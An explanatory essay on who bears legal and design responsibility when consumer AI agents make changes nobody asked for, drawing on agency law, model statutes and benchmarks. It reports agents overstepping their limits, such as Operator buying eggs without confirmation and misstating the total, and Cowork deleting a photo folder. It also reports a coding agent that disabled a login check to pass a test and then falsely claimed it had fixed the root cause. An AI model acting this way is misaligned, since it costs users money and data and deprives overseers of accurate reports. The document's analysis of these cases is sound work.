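# Who is responsible when a consumer AI agent makes small changes nobody asked for

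## What an unrequested change is and who stands behind an agent

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a newspaper technology columnist, asked an AI agent to find him cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files or buying goods, towards a goal a user gives it. Fowler was using Operator, which OpenAI had released that January. It ran its own web browser, clicking and typing on ordinary websites much as a person would.

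In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Fowler describes asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there, though he didn't think about that at the time. Operator first found eggs at $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and the order also included a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator never asked him to approve the purchase, and when it reported the purchase afterwards, it gave the wrong total ($19.68).

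Operator should have asked for the user's approval, a request known as a confirmation prompt. OpenAI had written in its launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), that the agent should do this before any significant action, including submitting an order. When Fowler told OpenAI what had happened, the company answered that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The purchase was an unrequested change, meaning an effect on the user's files, accounts, money or messages that the user didn't ask for and the task didn't require. Opening Instacart doesn't count, because although Fowler never asked Operator to do it, Operator couldn't compare grocery prices without opening a shop. Doing a requested task badly is a different problem, as when Operator got the date wrong on a calendar during Fowler's tests.

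Overreach is a narrower idea because it describes an agent's conduct, specifically going beyond what the user authorised while doing an ordinary task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this overeager behaviour and treats it as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can do the job well and still cause damage along the way. Most unrequested changes come from overreach or appear to, but some may come from a bug, as when a script deletes the wrong folder during a job the user assigned.

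### Three kinds of unrequested change

The simplest kind of unrequested change is an added action, where the agent does the job and something extra. If Fowler had asked Operator to buy the eggs, paying $3 for priority delivery would have been an added action. Another example is a coding agent rewriting a configuration file that the user never mentioned. Arguments about added actions tend to be about whether the agent had implied authority, which is permission to do what a task reasonably requires even though nobody stated it.

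An action of a different kind from the one requested is usually more alarming. Fowler wanted a price, but the agent made a purchase. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a more expensive case, which the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The task was to get him into Davos, but people will disagree about whether "arrange" could ever include agreeing to a sponsorship.

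The remaining kind is a requested action applied too widely. The user did ask for something to be deleted or sent, and the dispute is over how much the request permitted. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, meaning only to the in-house team, and the assistant sends it beyond that team. Qu and colleagues casually asked four agent products to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the backup.

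In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify cases like these as "boundary violations", a category they found in 261 of 695 documented incidents. They judge a violation by what the user understood they had delegated. That test is a sensible starting point, but it can't settle a legal dispute alone, because the merchant dealing with the agent can't know what the user understood.

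### Small actions and small losses

A change can be small as an action but cause a large loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, dated 7 February 2026, concerns the venture capitalist Nick Davidov, who asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads, edits and creates files in folders the user opens to it. Davidov had given it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photographs covering 15 years of weddings, travel and children growing up.

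A single command deleted the pictures. In a message quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Claude later attributed the loss to a script that ran a forced delete on a folder wrongly treated as separate and empty. The command bypassed the Trash, and the usual recovery tools failed. Davidov got the pictures back because Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

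This account comes entirely from Davidov's own posts and screenshot, and the database records it as an allegation. Claude's explanation that "the script had a bug" is plausible, but the message alone doesn't prove it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with a group of lawyers, warns that the reasons a model gives for its actions are generated text and may not match the process that produced those actions.

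In the egg purchase, by contrast, the agent spent someone's money, which is about as consequential an act as a shopping agent can perform, but the loss was only $31.43. The *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI released at launch, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. Those criteria seem a better guide than the size of the action. One mistake OpenAI found in testing was a medication reminder with the wrong date, a small error that could make someone miss a dose.

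Whether a change can be undone often depends on arrangements that have nothing to do with the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a user who wanted Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache. It deleted an entire drive partition, and recovery largely failed. Davidov could recover his family's photographs because he had iCloud and was still within its 30-day recovery period. After that, they would have been permanently lost.

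### The chain of parties

The law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so the agent can't owe anybody money, and responsibility has to fall on the people and companies around it. Yao explains that under a California statute, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

The model developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model, is the furthest from the user. It chooses the training data, runs safety tests and influences how reliably the model follows instructions. It has much less control over where the model is used or what people type into it.

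The next party is the product builder, which turns a model into the agent a consumer uses (IMDA calls this party the system provider). The builder controls the agent framework, the software around the model that gives it tools, sets its permissions and determines when it must ask. The builder also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that generally take priority over the user's, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). Qu and colleagues found that the framework affected overreach more than the choice of model did.

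A tool or service provider supplies what the agent uses, such as a cloud drive, a payment interface or a program that operates a browser. It decides what an access key allows, but not when an agent will use the key. In a business case that Wang and colleagues include, a coding agent from the software company Cursor deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token meant for managing web domains, but the token also gave undisclosed permission to delete live data on the hosting service Railway.

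The user gives the agent its task and access, and can watch, approve or stop the work where the product allows it. Fowler gave the agent a task and access, then left the room while it worked. OpenAI's announcement described roughly this use, with the product working for you independently, so it is hard to call his absence strange.

The last group is the outsiders, meaning the merchant who takes the order, the bank that moves the money, and anyone who receives a message. They control very little and can mostly just challenge the result. Some have ties to the agent's developer. OpenAI, for example, named Instacart among the companies it was working with on Operator. Others have no connection at all. In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, a person lost a place on a waitlist because somebody else's agent was testing what a booking system would let it do, and the agent could not restore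 it.

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI made both Operator and the model inside it, and Anthropic did the same with Cowork. This helps customers, who can complain to that company without first working out whether the model or the framework failed, and the company can't blame a supplier. IMDA's group observed that a developer knows its model but not the eventual use, while a builder knows the use but can't do much about the model's underlying behaviour. OpenAI had both kinds of knowledge and control with Operator, so it couldn't use the common excuse of lacking one or the other.

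OpenAI described layers of safeguards in the model's training, system-level checks, product design and policy enforcement. Anyone who wants to show that the company was careless, or just to fix the fault, still has to find out which of these failed.

### Liability, design responsibility and blame

"Who is responsible?" covers at least three questions. Legal liability is about who pays, design responsibility is about who should have prevented the change, and blame is about who was morally at fault. Philosophers have made similar distinctions for decades. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the responsibility that comes with a role, causal responsibility, liability, and the capacity to be responsible.

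In the egg case, responsibility for the design is easy to assign. OpenAI had said the agent should ask, it didn't, and OpenAI admitted the failure. The admission did not settle liability. In the statement Fowler quoted, the company promised stricter confirmation requirements but did not mention the $31.43.

On the usual philosophical account, described in the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023), people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. Fowler controlled the logins but had little reason to think a price search would end in a purchase. OpenAI was better informed, because in its own tests before launch the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The company therefore had reason to expect that some purchases would go through without confirmation.

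People assigned responsibility for the photographs differently. Landymore's headline referred to a "blundering husband", while Davidov said the technology was not ready to go mainstream. In its January 2026 launch post, *Cowork*, Anthropic said that Claude would ask before significant actions, but also warned that it might misinterpret instructions and could delete local files. On its current help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the company tells customers "You remain responsible for all actions" that Claude takes on their behalf. The same page describes a permission prompt that must appear before any permanent deletion. Anthropic can consistently make this claim about liability and accept responsibility for the design. A warning may well affect who pays, but it doesn't affect whether a better design would have stopped the deletion.

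Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the loss. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. In product cases it applies when the product is defective, meaning not safe enough, which EU and US law test differently. Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Fowler's $31.43 is a clear example, but deleted photographs are harder to classify, and the EU now has a specific rule for lost data. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover money from another party that contributed to the harm. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the EU version, in which a company that has compensated the injured person can pursue others liable for the same damage.

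### The order of questions

The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Did the user authorise the change, expressly or by implication? If so, the change is normally the user's own act, however much they regret it.
2. Which layer produced it: the model, the framework, a tool, or the instruction itself? With a single company behind both model and product, this can wait until someone has to prove a fault.
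3. What kind of loss followed? Money, files and injury open different doors in law, and a loss that someone has already reversed may leave little to claim.
4. Which legal route fits that loss? Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, lists agency law, product liability, contract and specific statutes as the candidates. For a small purchase, a refund may make all of them academic.
5. How far does the user's own conduct count? Broad access or an ignored warning may reduce what the user recovers without excusing the company.
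6. Who can recover from whom? Recourse comes last because it only arises once somebody has paid.

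## Deciding whether the user authorised the change

Users rarely tell an agent everything it may and may not do, so anyone judging a case has to infer what the user permitted from incomplete evidence. It makes sense to look first at the words of the request, then at standing instructions and permissions, then at what the task required, then at what a reasonable user would expect, and finally at whether the user accepted the result afterwards.

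Most of this section draws on agency law, the law on people who act for others. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006 as a summary of the case law. It isn't binding, but courts often follow it. In its terms, the person who gives the task is the principal and the person who carries it out is the agent.

### The five steps

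Express authority is permission that a user states in words, and its scope is what those words mean in context. Fowler asked Operator to "find" eggs. Had he written "get me some eggs", he would have found it much harder to argue that the purchase was unauthorised, but only slightly harder to argue this about the $3 priority fee. Because a few words can matter this much, some experiments on overreach delete the statement of scope from a prompt to see what changes.

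Standing instructions and permissions can widen or narrow the request. A user might have told the agent last month never to spend more than $50 without asking, or switched on a setting that lets it send email. Davidov's permission to delete temporary Office files doesn't cover photographs. Fowler's logins made it possible for Operator to pay, but they didn't give it permission to. The builder's promises count too. Because OpenAI had promised a confirmation prompt, a user who logged in could fairly assume that Operator would buy nothing without further approval.

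The next step is to ask what the task required, which is a question of implied authority. The Restatement treats this as part of actual authority, the permission that exists between principal and agent, and limits it to what the agent reasonably understands. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai give the example of someone told to send a document by overnight mail, for up to $100, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. Choosing UPS is probably within the agent's authority if the post has been unreliable lately. Spending $150 isn't, and a human agent who did so might have to pay the extra $50. For an AI agent, a useful check is whether it could have finished the task without making the change.

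Those three steps leave many disputes unsettled, and these depend on what a reasonable user would have expected. Heyneman's agent had to write to people to arrange a speaking slot, and perhaps it could have accepted a free one. Very few people who make that request would expect to owe 24,000 francs as a result. What a user would expect can also depend on circumstances. Riedl and Desai point out that an agent told to buy groceries at the best price faces a difficulty just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the best price for eggs may be more than the user wants to pay.

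The last step is to check for ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised act after the event. Under the Restatement, a principal can ratify an act expressly or through conduct that reasonably implies consent, and the act is then treated as authorised from the start. The principal has to know the material facts and can't keep the good part of a transaction while rejecting the rest. If Fowler had replied "fine" to the wrong total that Operator gave him, he wouldn't have ratified the purchase, because he didn't know the real price. If he had seen the real total and then eaten the eggs, the merchant would have a decent argument that he had ratified it.

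Ratification normally excuses the agent as well, but a principal who accepts the deal only to avoid a loss keeps any claim against the agent. By analogy, a user who accepts an unwanted booking only because cancelling would cost more keeps any claim against the company that built the AI agent.

### Where the analogy with a human agent strains

These rules are borrowed from agency law. The Restatement's commentary says a computer program cannot legally be an agent and treats it as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. An AI agent can't agree to act for anyone or repay the $50.

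Implied authority is also hard to apply to software, because the limit for a human agent is what that person reasonably understood. A court would have to substitute another test, most plausibly what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* compares implied authority to value alignment, the training that makes a model act on what people want even where the instructions are incomplete. The comparison describes well what builders are trying to achieve, but it doesn't settle who pays when they fail. Riedl and Desai were also not very worried about accidents in online shopping, because they expected alignment training, merchants' technical checks and reversible card payments to catch most of them. The 261 boundary violations that Wang and colleagues later collected suggest this was a bit optimistic, although a collection of incidents can't show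 how often agents get things right.

Checking authorisation isn't enough, especially with shopping agents, because an authorised purchase can still be disloyal. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and can't secretly profit from the job. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because its builder has a deal with that seller. The purchase passes every step of the authorisation test, since the user asked for the item and the price is under the limit, but the user has lost $25 and will probably never find out. Riedl and Desai trace the risk to the system prompt, which can include a preference for certain sellers that the user never sees.

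The remaining gap concerns disclosure to outsiders. When a human agent has authority and reveals who the principal is, the contract is between the principal and the outsider. An agent who hides the principal's existence, or claims authority that doesn't exist, can be personally liable. These rules let a merchant deal with a stranger's representative without investigating first, because there will be somebody to sue. If the representative is a program, the merchant loses that protection unless the law makes the user or the builder liable in its place. Riedl and Desai think payment details will give sellers most of what they need to know about who is buying. They worry more about cases such as restaurant bookings, where a bot can reserve a table without showing that anyone will turn up or pay.

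### Bound to the merchant, wronged by the builder

Whether a transaction binds the user to a merchant is a separate question from whether the user has a complaint against the builder, though people often assume that answering one settles the other. Agency law has long separated them through apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. If a company gives someone the title of vice president and a matching business card, a supplier can usually hold the company to a contract that person signs, even if the company had privately forbidden it. Any complaint the company has is then against the vice president, not the supplier.

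Consumer agents fit this pattern loosely. When an agent works in the user's browser, the merchant sees a familiar account, a saved card and the usual delivery address. The merchant may think it is dealing with the customer directly, and if so, it isn't relying on anyone's apparent authority. The result is likely to be similar, because the merchant has good reason to treat the order as the customer's.

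The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, supports that result. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step. Such an agent can form a contract with another agent or with a person, even if nobody was aware of what the agents did or of the terms they reached. An order can therefore be binding even though no human looked at it, but ordinary contract law still decides whether there was a contract and what it contained.

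UETA also has a rule on errors that seems at first to fit Fowler's case. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid the consequences if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also notify the other party promptly on learning of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have used or benefited from it. Businesses can't remove this right by contract.

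The rule covers errors made by the individual, but here the user's software made the error. Online shops also tend to show a page where the customer can review the order before paying. The agent clicks through it, but the shop can still say that it offered the opportunity. A court might stretch the wording to treat the agent's error as the user's, but the review page would remain an obstacle. Otherwise the user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, or on the separate authorisation rules for card and bank payments.

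In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that addresses unexpected behaviour more directly. It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. The official guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The builder of a consumer agent partly controls its parameters, but the consumer deploys it and benefits from it, so the consumer will usually count as the user.

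Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the first condition depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances, including the type of transaction and the parties' past dealings. Information about how the system works may also count, although the guide notes that users might not readily understand it.

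Fowler could probably meet the first condition, since he had asked only for a search. He would fail the second in most versions of the story, because an order for a dozen eggs looks like any other grocery order. Instacart was working with OpenAI and might have been able to tell that Operator had placed the order, but it still wouldn't have known that the customer didn't want one. Article 8 would help more when an order is obviously strange, such as 400 dozen eggs for a flat.

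The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* proposes a more protective scheme. The institute is an independent body that drafts proposals for European legislators, so its rules aren't law either. They treat the contract for supplying the assistant separately from the contracts a consumer makes with its help, the same division as between builder and merchant. They also cover a supplier's liability to third parties. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when those actions deviate from reasonable expectations. The institute's summary includes no condition about what the trader knew, so the rule as summarised would help Fowler where UNCITRAL's would not.

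Letting the consumer out of the sale shifts the loss to somebody else. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang raised concerns about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and thought some of the liability rules too heavy for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission also worried that parts of the scheme were too rigid. It seems right to protect a consumer who could not have foreseen a purchase, but a grocer who packed and delivered the eggs could not have foreseen the problem either. Only the assistant's supplier could have prevented it, which is a good reason to let the consumer out of the sale only if the trader can recover the loss from the supplier.

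Article 6 addresses the problem earlier by requiring suppliers to build in a chance for the consumer to confirm an action or object to it, or else to let consumers opt out entirely. The choice between confirming and objecting affects the later argument about authorisation. Silence counts as refusal if the agent must wait for the user to agree, but if it goes ahead unless the user objects, someone who missed the notification can appear to have approved.

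The same difficulty appears in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft for contracts between businesses, which offers several ways to handle an unexpected outcome. One requires the business using the system to give prompt notice if it rejects the outcome, but also lets it choose to accept the outcome, much like ratification. Another makes the outcome binding if no prompt notice arrives. The draft also proposes three definitions of "unexpected": outside the limits in the contract, outside what the parties could reasonably expect, or outside the settings the user chose. Consumers seldom negotiate limits or adjust detailed settings, so only the definition based on reasonable expectation would often help them.

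These attribution rules do not absolve the builder. UNCITRAL's guide states that the Model Law does not affect any claim the user may have against the company providing the system. A user can owe the merchant for an order and still have a good complaint against the builder that the agent did not follow instructions. If the merchant cancels the sale and refunds everything, however, the user has little left to claim from the builder, even though the product failed.

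### When the platform refuses permission

A user can also authorise something that a platform forbids. Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. Amazon complained that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge expected Amazon to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

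On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction, in a ruling that depended on how Comet works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, while the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity doesn't access them. They were also uneasy about a reading of a criminal statute that could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

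The judges in this ruling decided only what "access" means. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. The ruling therefore doesn't give builders proof that everything an agent does is the user's doing. If the Assistant bought something nobody had asked for, the decision wouldn't settle who should pay.

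The Ninth Circuit's decision also does not give users a right to use their agents on Amazon. McCarthy (2026) reports the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on a blog run by the law professor Eric Goldman. In his added comments, Goldman quotes a footnote preserving Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users, and wonders what claims Amazon might now bring against those users. A customer could therefore authorise every click and still breach their contract with Amazon.

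The case is still going. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August reasoning may not hold if new evidence changes the court's understanding of which computer communicates with which.

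### A dentist appointment and a gym class

Suppose Maya tells her agent, "Move my dentist appointment to Thursday." The dentist has three free slots that day. The agent books the one at six o'clock, finds that it clashes with a gym class, and cancels the class. The gym charges a $15 late-cancellation fee and gives her place to someone on the waiting list.

Maya authorised the new appointment but not the cancellation. She didn't mention the gym, and the agent could have picked another slot. Even if six o'clock had been the only one available, it could have booked the dentist and left her to decide about the class. The best argument that she authorised the cancellation is that she can't be in two places at once. That argument would be stronger if she had been on a plane, cancelling had been free only until midnight, and missing the class had cost $30. On these facts, a reasonable user would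 expect a message about the clash.

Changing the instruction changes the answer:

- **"Move it to Thursday at six and cancel whatever clashes."** She expressly authorised the cancellation, and the fee is an ordinary consequence of it. There would be more to argue about if the clash had been a job interview, since "whatever" rarely means quite everything.
- **"Move it to Thursday and make the evening work."** Now she has invited some rearranging, so the case turns on implied authority. Swapping the class for a free session at eight would probably be fine, particularly if she had let the agent do that before. Giving up a place she can't get back, and paying for the privilege, seems to me to go too far without asking.
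- **"Move it to Thursday, but don't change anything else."** The cancellation breaks an express limit, and no amount of helpfulness creates implied authority to do what the user has ruled out. If every slot clashes, the agent has to come back and tell her.

In all four versions, the gym sees a cancellation from Maya's account. Article 7 of the UNCITRAL law would attribute it to her, and Article 8 wouldn't help her because the gym had no reason to suspect a mistake. UETA's error rule is also unlikely to help if the gym's app displayed an "Are you sure?" screen and the agent clicked yes. The European Law Institute's Article 22 might help her in the original version and the last one. Under the law that applies to most people, Maya probably owes the $15 in every version, and the wording of her request mainly determines whether she can fairly ask the builder to cover it.

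Her response could still change that. If the agent reports the cancellation and the fee, and she replies that she didn't feel like going anyway, she has accepted both. If the agent doesn't mention the fee, the same reply doesn't mean she has accepted the $15 charge.

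## Tracing the change to the model, the product or the instruction

Maya never authorised her agent to cancel the gym class, but she can't tell from that alone what went wrong. The model may have treated a request about the dentist as permission to rearrange her whole evening. Or the model may have flagged the cancellation as something to check with her, and the framework let it go ahead without asking. She may also have worded the request in a way that nearly every agent misreads. Each explanation means a different party for her to complain to and a different problem to fix.

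### Keeping a record and running the task again

Tracing a change starts with saving the evidence, because a builder can replace the model behind a product overnight. A useful record contains the exact request, any standing instructions, the permissions and connected accounts, the versions of the product and the model, and a log of every action. It should also show which confirmation prompts appeared and how the user answered them. Any copy of the files or account settings from before the task also helps.

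The log has to come from the software, not from the agent's own account. In one experiment, Qu and colleagues told a coding agent to make a failing test pass. It disabled the login check that was blocking the test, then reported that it had found and fixed the root cause. The researchers' recording system used two channels because a log of typed commands misses edits that an agent makes with its built-in tools. The system also compared the files before and after each run.

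With a record in hand, an investigator can run the task again on a copy of the account, never on the real one. One rerun proves very little because a language model's output is partly random, so the same request may lead to a deletion in one run and a question to the user in the next. Suppose an agent oversteps in 17% of runs. A single rerun will look fine 83% of the time, and even ten reruns will all look fine about once in every six attempts. Someone who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs about 16 runs, or about 300 if the fault occurs in 1% of them. Comparing two versions of a task takes more runs than detecting a fault that occurs at the same 17% rate. Telling a 17% rate from a 4% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 90 runs of each version.

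After establishing how often the change occurs, the investigator varies one element at a time:

- **The wording.** If adding "don't change anything else" stops the behaviour, the openness of the request was part of the cause.
- **The model.** If a different model in the same product behaves well, suspicion falls on the original model.
- **The framework.** If the same model behaves well in a different product, suspicion falls on the original product.
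- **The permissions.** In the PocketOS case, an access token that really did only manage web domains would have made the deletion impossible, whatever the model decided.

For safety testing, Wang and colleagues similarly recommend holding the model and the task fixed, varying the configuration, and asking what the user could have seen, stopped or undone. They point out that a version of Operator that could only report prices would have given Fowler a list of eggs without buying any.

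Maya can't do most of this herself. She can change her wording and her permissions, but she can't put another company's model into the product, and the builder probably holds the detailed logs. A $15 fee is also too small to justify running 90 tests. The procedure is realistic for a builder fixing a fault, a regulator with many similar complaints, or an expert in a dispute over a large loss.

Tracing a change also shows only what caused it. A framework can often block a mistake that the model caused. When Operator bought the eggs, the model may have failed to ask, but a lock on the payment step could still have stopped the order. An investigator who traces the fault to the model hasn't shown that the product builder did enough.

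### Changing the instruction

Much of the evidence on wording comes from Overeager-Bench, a set of tests that Qu and colleagues released in May 2026. Each of its 500 scenarios pairs an ordinary coding request with something nearby that the agent should leave alone. They did about 7,500 runs on four agent products: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. They used six models but did not test every model with every product. They switched off interactive confirmation, so the results describe what agents do when no user is there to approve or refuse their actions.

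A run counts as overeager if the agent makes a change outside what the request authorised, or reads a sensitive file without permission. Fixed rules are used to score each run. In a check of 50 runs, human reviewers upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found no overeager runs that the rules had missed, so the headline rates are probably a little high.

To isolate the effect of wording, Qu and colleagues used a separate set of 76 tasks. They gave Claude Code two versions of each request, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent had permission to do. With the model GLM-4.6, removing that paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

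This result is weaker support for telling users to state their limits than it appears, because the effect is much smaller elsewhere. The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In the main set of 500, where the files, distractions and style of request also vary, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without a statement of scope and 11.8% with an explicit one. A gap of 2.6 points on samples of that size could easily be chance. The small set was also unstable. When the team regenerated it with a different random seed, one of the rates without a statement of scope fell from 21.1% to 6.6%.

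The finding also matters for testing. A company that spells out the limits in every test prompt will measure only how well its agent follows written limits. Its customers will mostly write things like "tidy this up", which leaves the agent to work out the limits for itself.

A small addition to a request can also lead an agent to make a harmful change. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took a task that asked for a script to append one file to another and renumber the lines, and added that the script shouldn't append the same content again if run twice. The agent complied by emptying the file it had copied from, so the user got the correct result but lost the original file.

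Leading agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks in that benchmark, but only 37% without causing the particular harm each task tested for. The 37% needs careful interpretation because every task was chosen after at least one agent had caused damage while completing it. The researchers rewrote each task up to five times until this happened, then selected the best 150 of 1,046 successes. More worryingly, stronger agents that had played no part in the selection also caused harm on these tasks.

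The extra sentence did cause the damage in the experiment, but that is a weak argument for clearing the builder of responsibility. No reader would take the sentence as a request for an empty file, and a product that accepts instructions in ordinary language has to handle ordinary sentences.

### Changing the framework

Overeager-Bench also appeared to show that the framework matters more than the model. On the three models that all four frameworks could run, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Switching models within Claude Code changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points, but switching frameworks could change it by more.

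Qu and colleagues attributed OpenHands's low rates to its habit of asking before it continues. That explanation isn't completely satisfying, since their test setup turned off OpenHands's confirmation mode too. OpenHands's average is also less reassuring for desktop cleaning, because in a repeat of the experiment it overstepped in 20% of its cleanup runs, compared with 8% for Claude Code. There were only 25 cleanup scenarios, though.

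A second benchmark, also from May 2026 and largely by the same researchers, gives a very different picture of OpenHands. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, ran 10,000 tests, 500 for each combination of the same four products with five models. Agents overstepped in 19.51% of runs. The lowest rate was 4.80%, for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the highest was 57.20%, for OpenHands with GLM-5. The clearest comparison uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that appears in both benchmarks:

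| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager-Bench | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

OpenHands goes from the most restrained product to the least restrained, even with the same model. The most likely reason is the difference in scoring. SNARE keeps the earlier kind of rule but also flags any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this catches changes a user would have accepted. If OpenHands tends to leave working files behind, some of that 42.8% is untidiness rather than damage.

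SNARE also tries harder to provoke overreach. It uses Thompson sampling, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how often each type of scenario triggers the behaviour and gives more of the later runs to the types that seem to trigger it most. It then adds pressure to the request or the files, such as a claim that a demo is five minutes away. One of the added phrases is "Feel free to clean up anything else", which sounds a lot like permission. The researchers describe their results as elicitation rates, meaning how often their method can draw out the behaviour, not how often a normal user would see it.

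So does the framework matter most? SNARE's own analysis says yes. It attributes 56.1% of the variation between combinations to the framework, 20.8% to the model and 23.1% to particular pairings of the two. But a lot of this comes from OpenHands. Without it, the other three products average between 11.2% and 16.1%, while the five models, averaged across those three products, run from 5.5% to 20.3%. Among those products, the choice of model made the bigger difference. (The same exercise on Overeager-Bench still favours the framework, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

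The software around a model can change its behaviour several times over, and testing the model alone won't show how a product will act. That isn't enough to presume that the framework is at fault in any given case, let alone to produce a stable ranking of products.

Some of the overstepping depends on the particular pairing of model and framework, which makes it hard to blame either one alone. GLM-5 overstepped in 8% of runs inside Claude Code and 57.2% inside OpenHands, while GPT-5.3-Codex overstepped in 22.6% of runs inside OpenHands. If different companies supply the model and the framework, each can produce a test in which its own component looks fine.

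Swapping the model or product doesn't help locate the cause when nearly every combination overreaches. Of SNARE's 1,000 scenarios, 26 triggered overreach in at least 80% of the model and product combinations tested on them. A change that nearly every agent makes probably comes from the request or its surroundings. This doesn't mean the user is at fault, but it makes it hard to single out one model or product as unusually bad.

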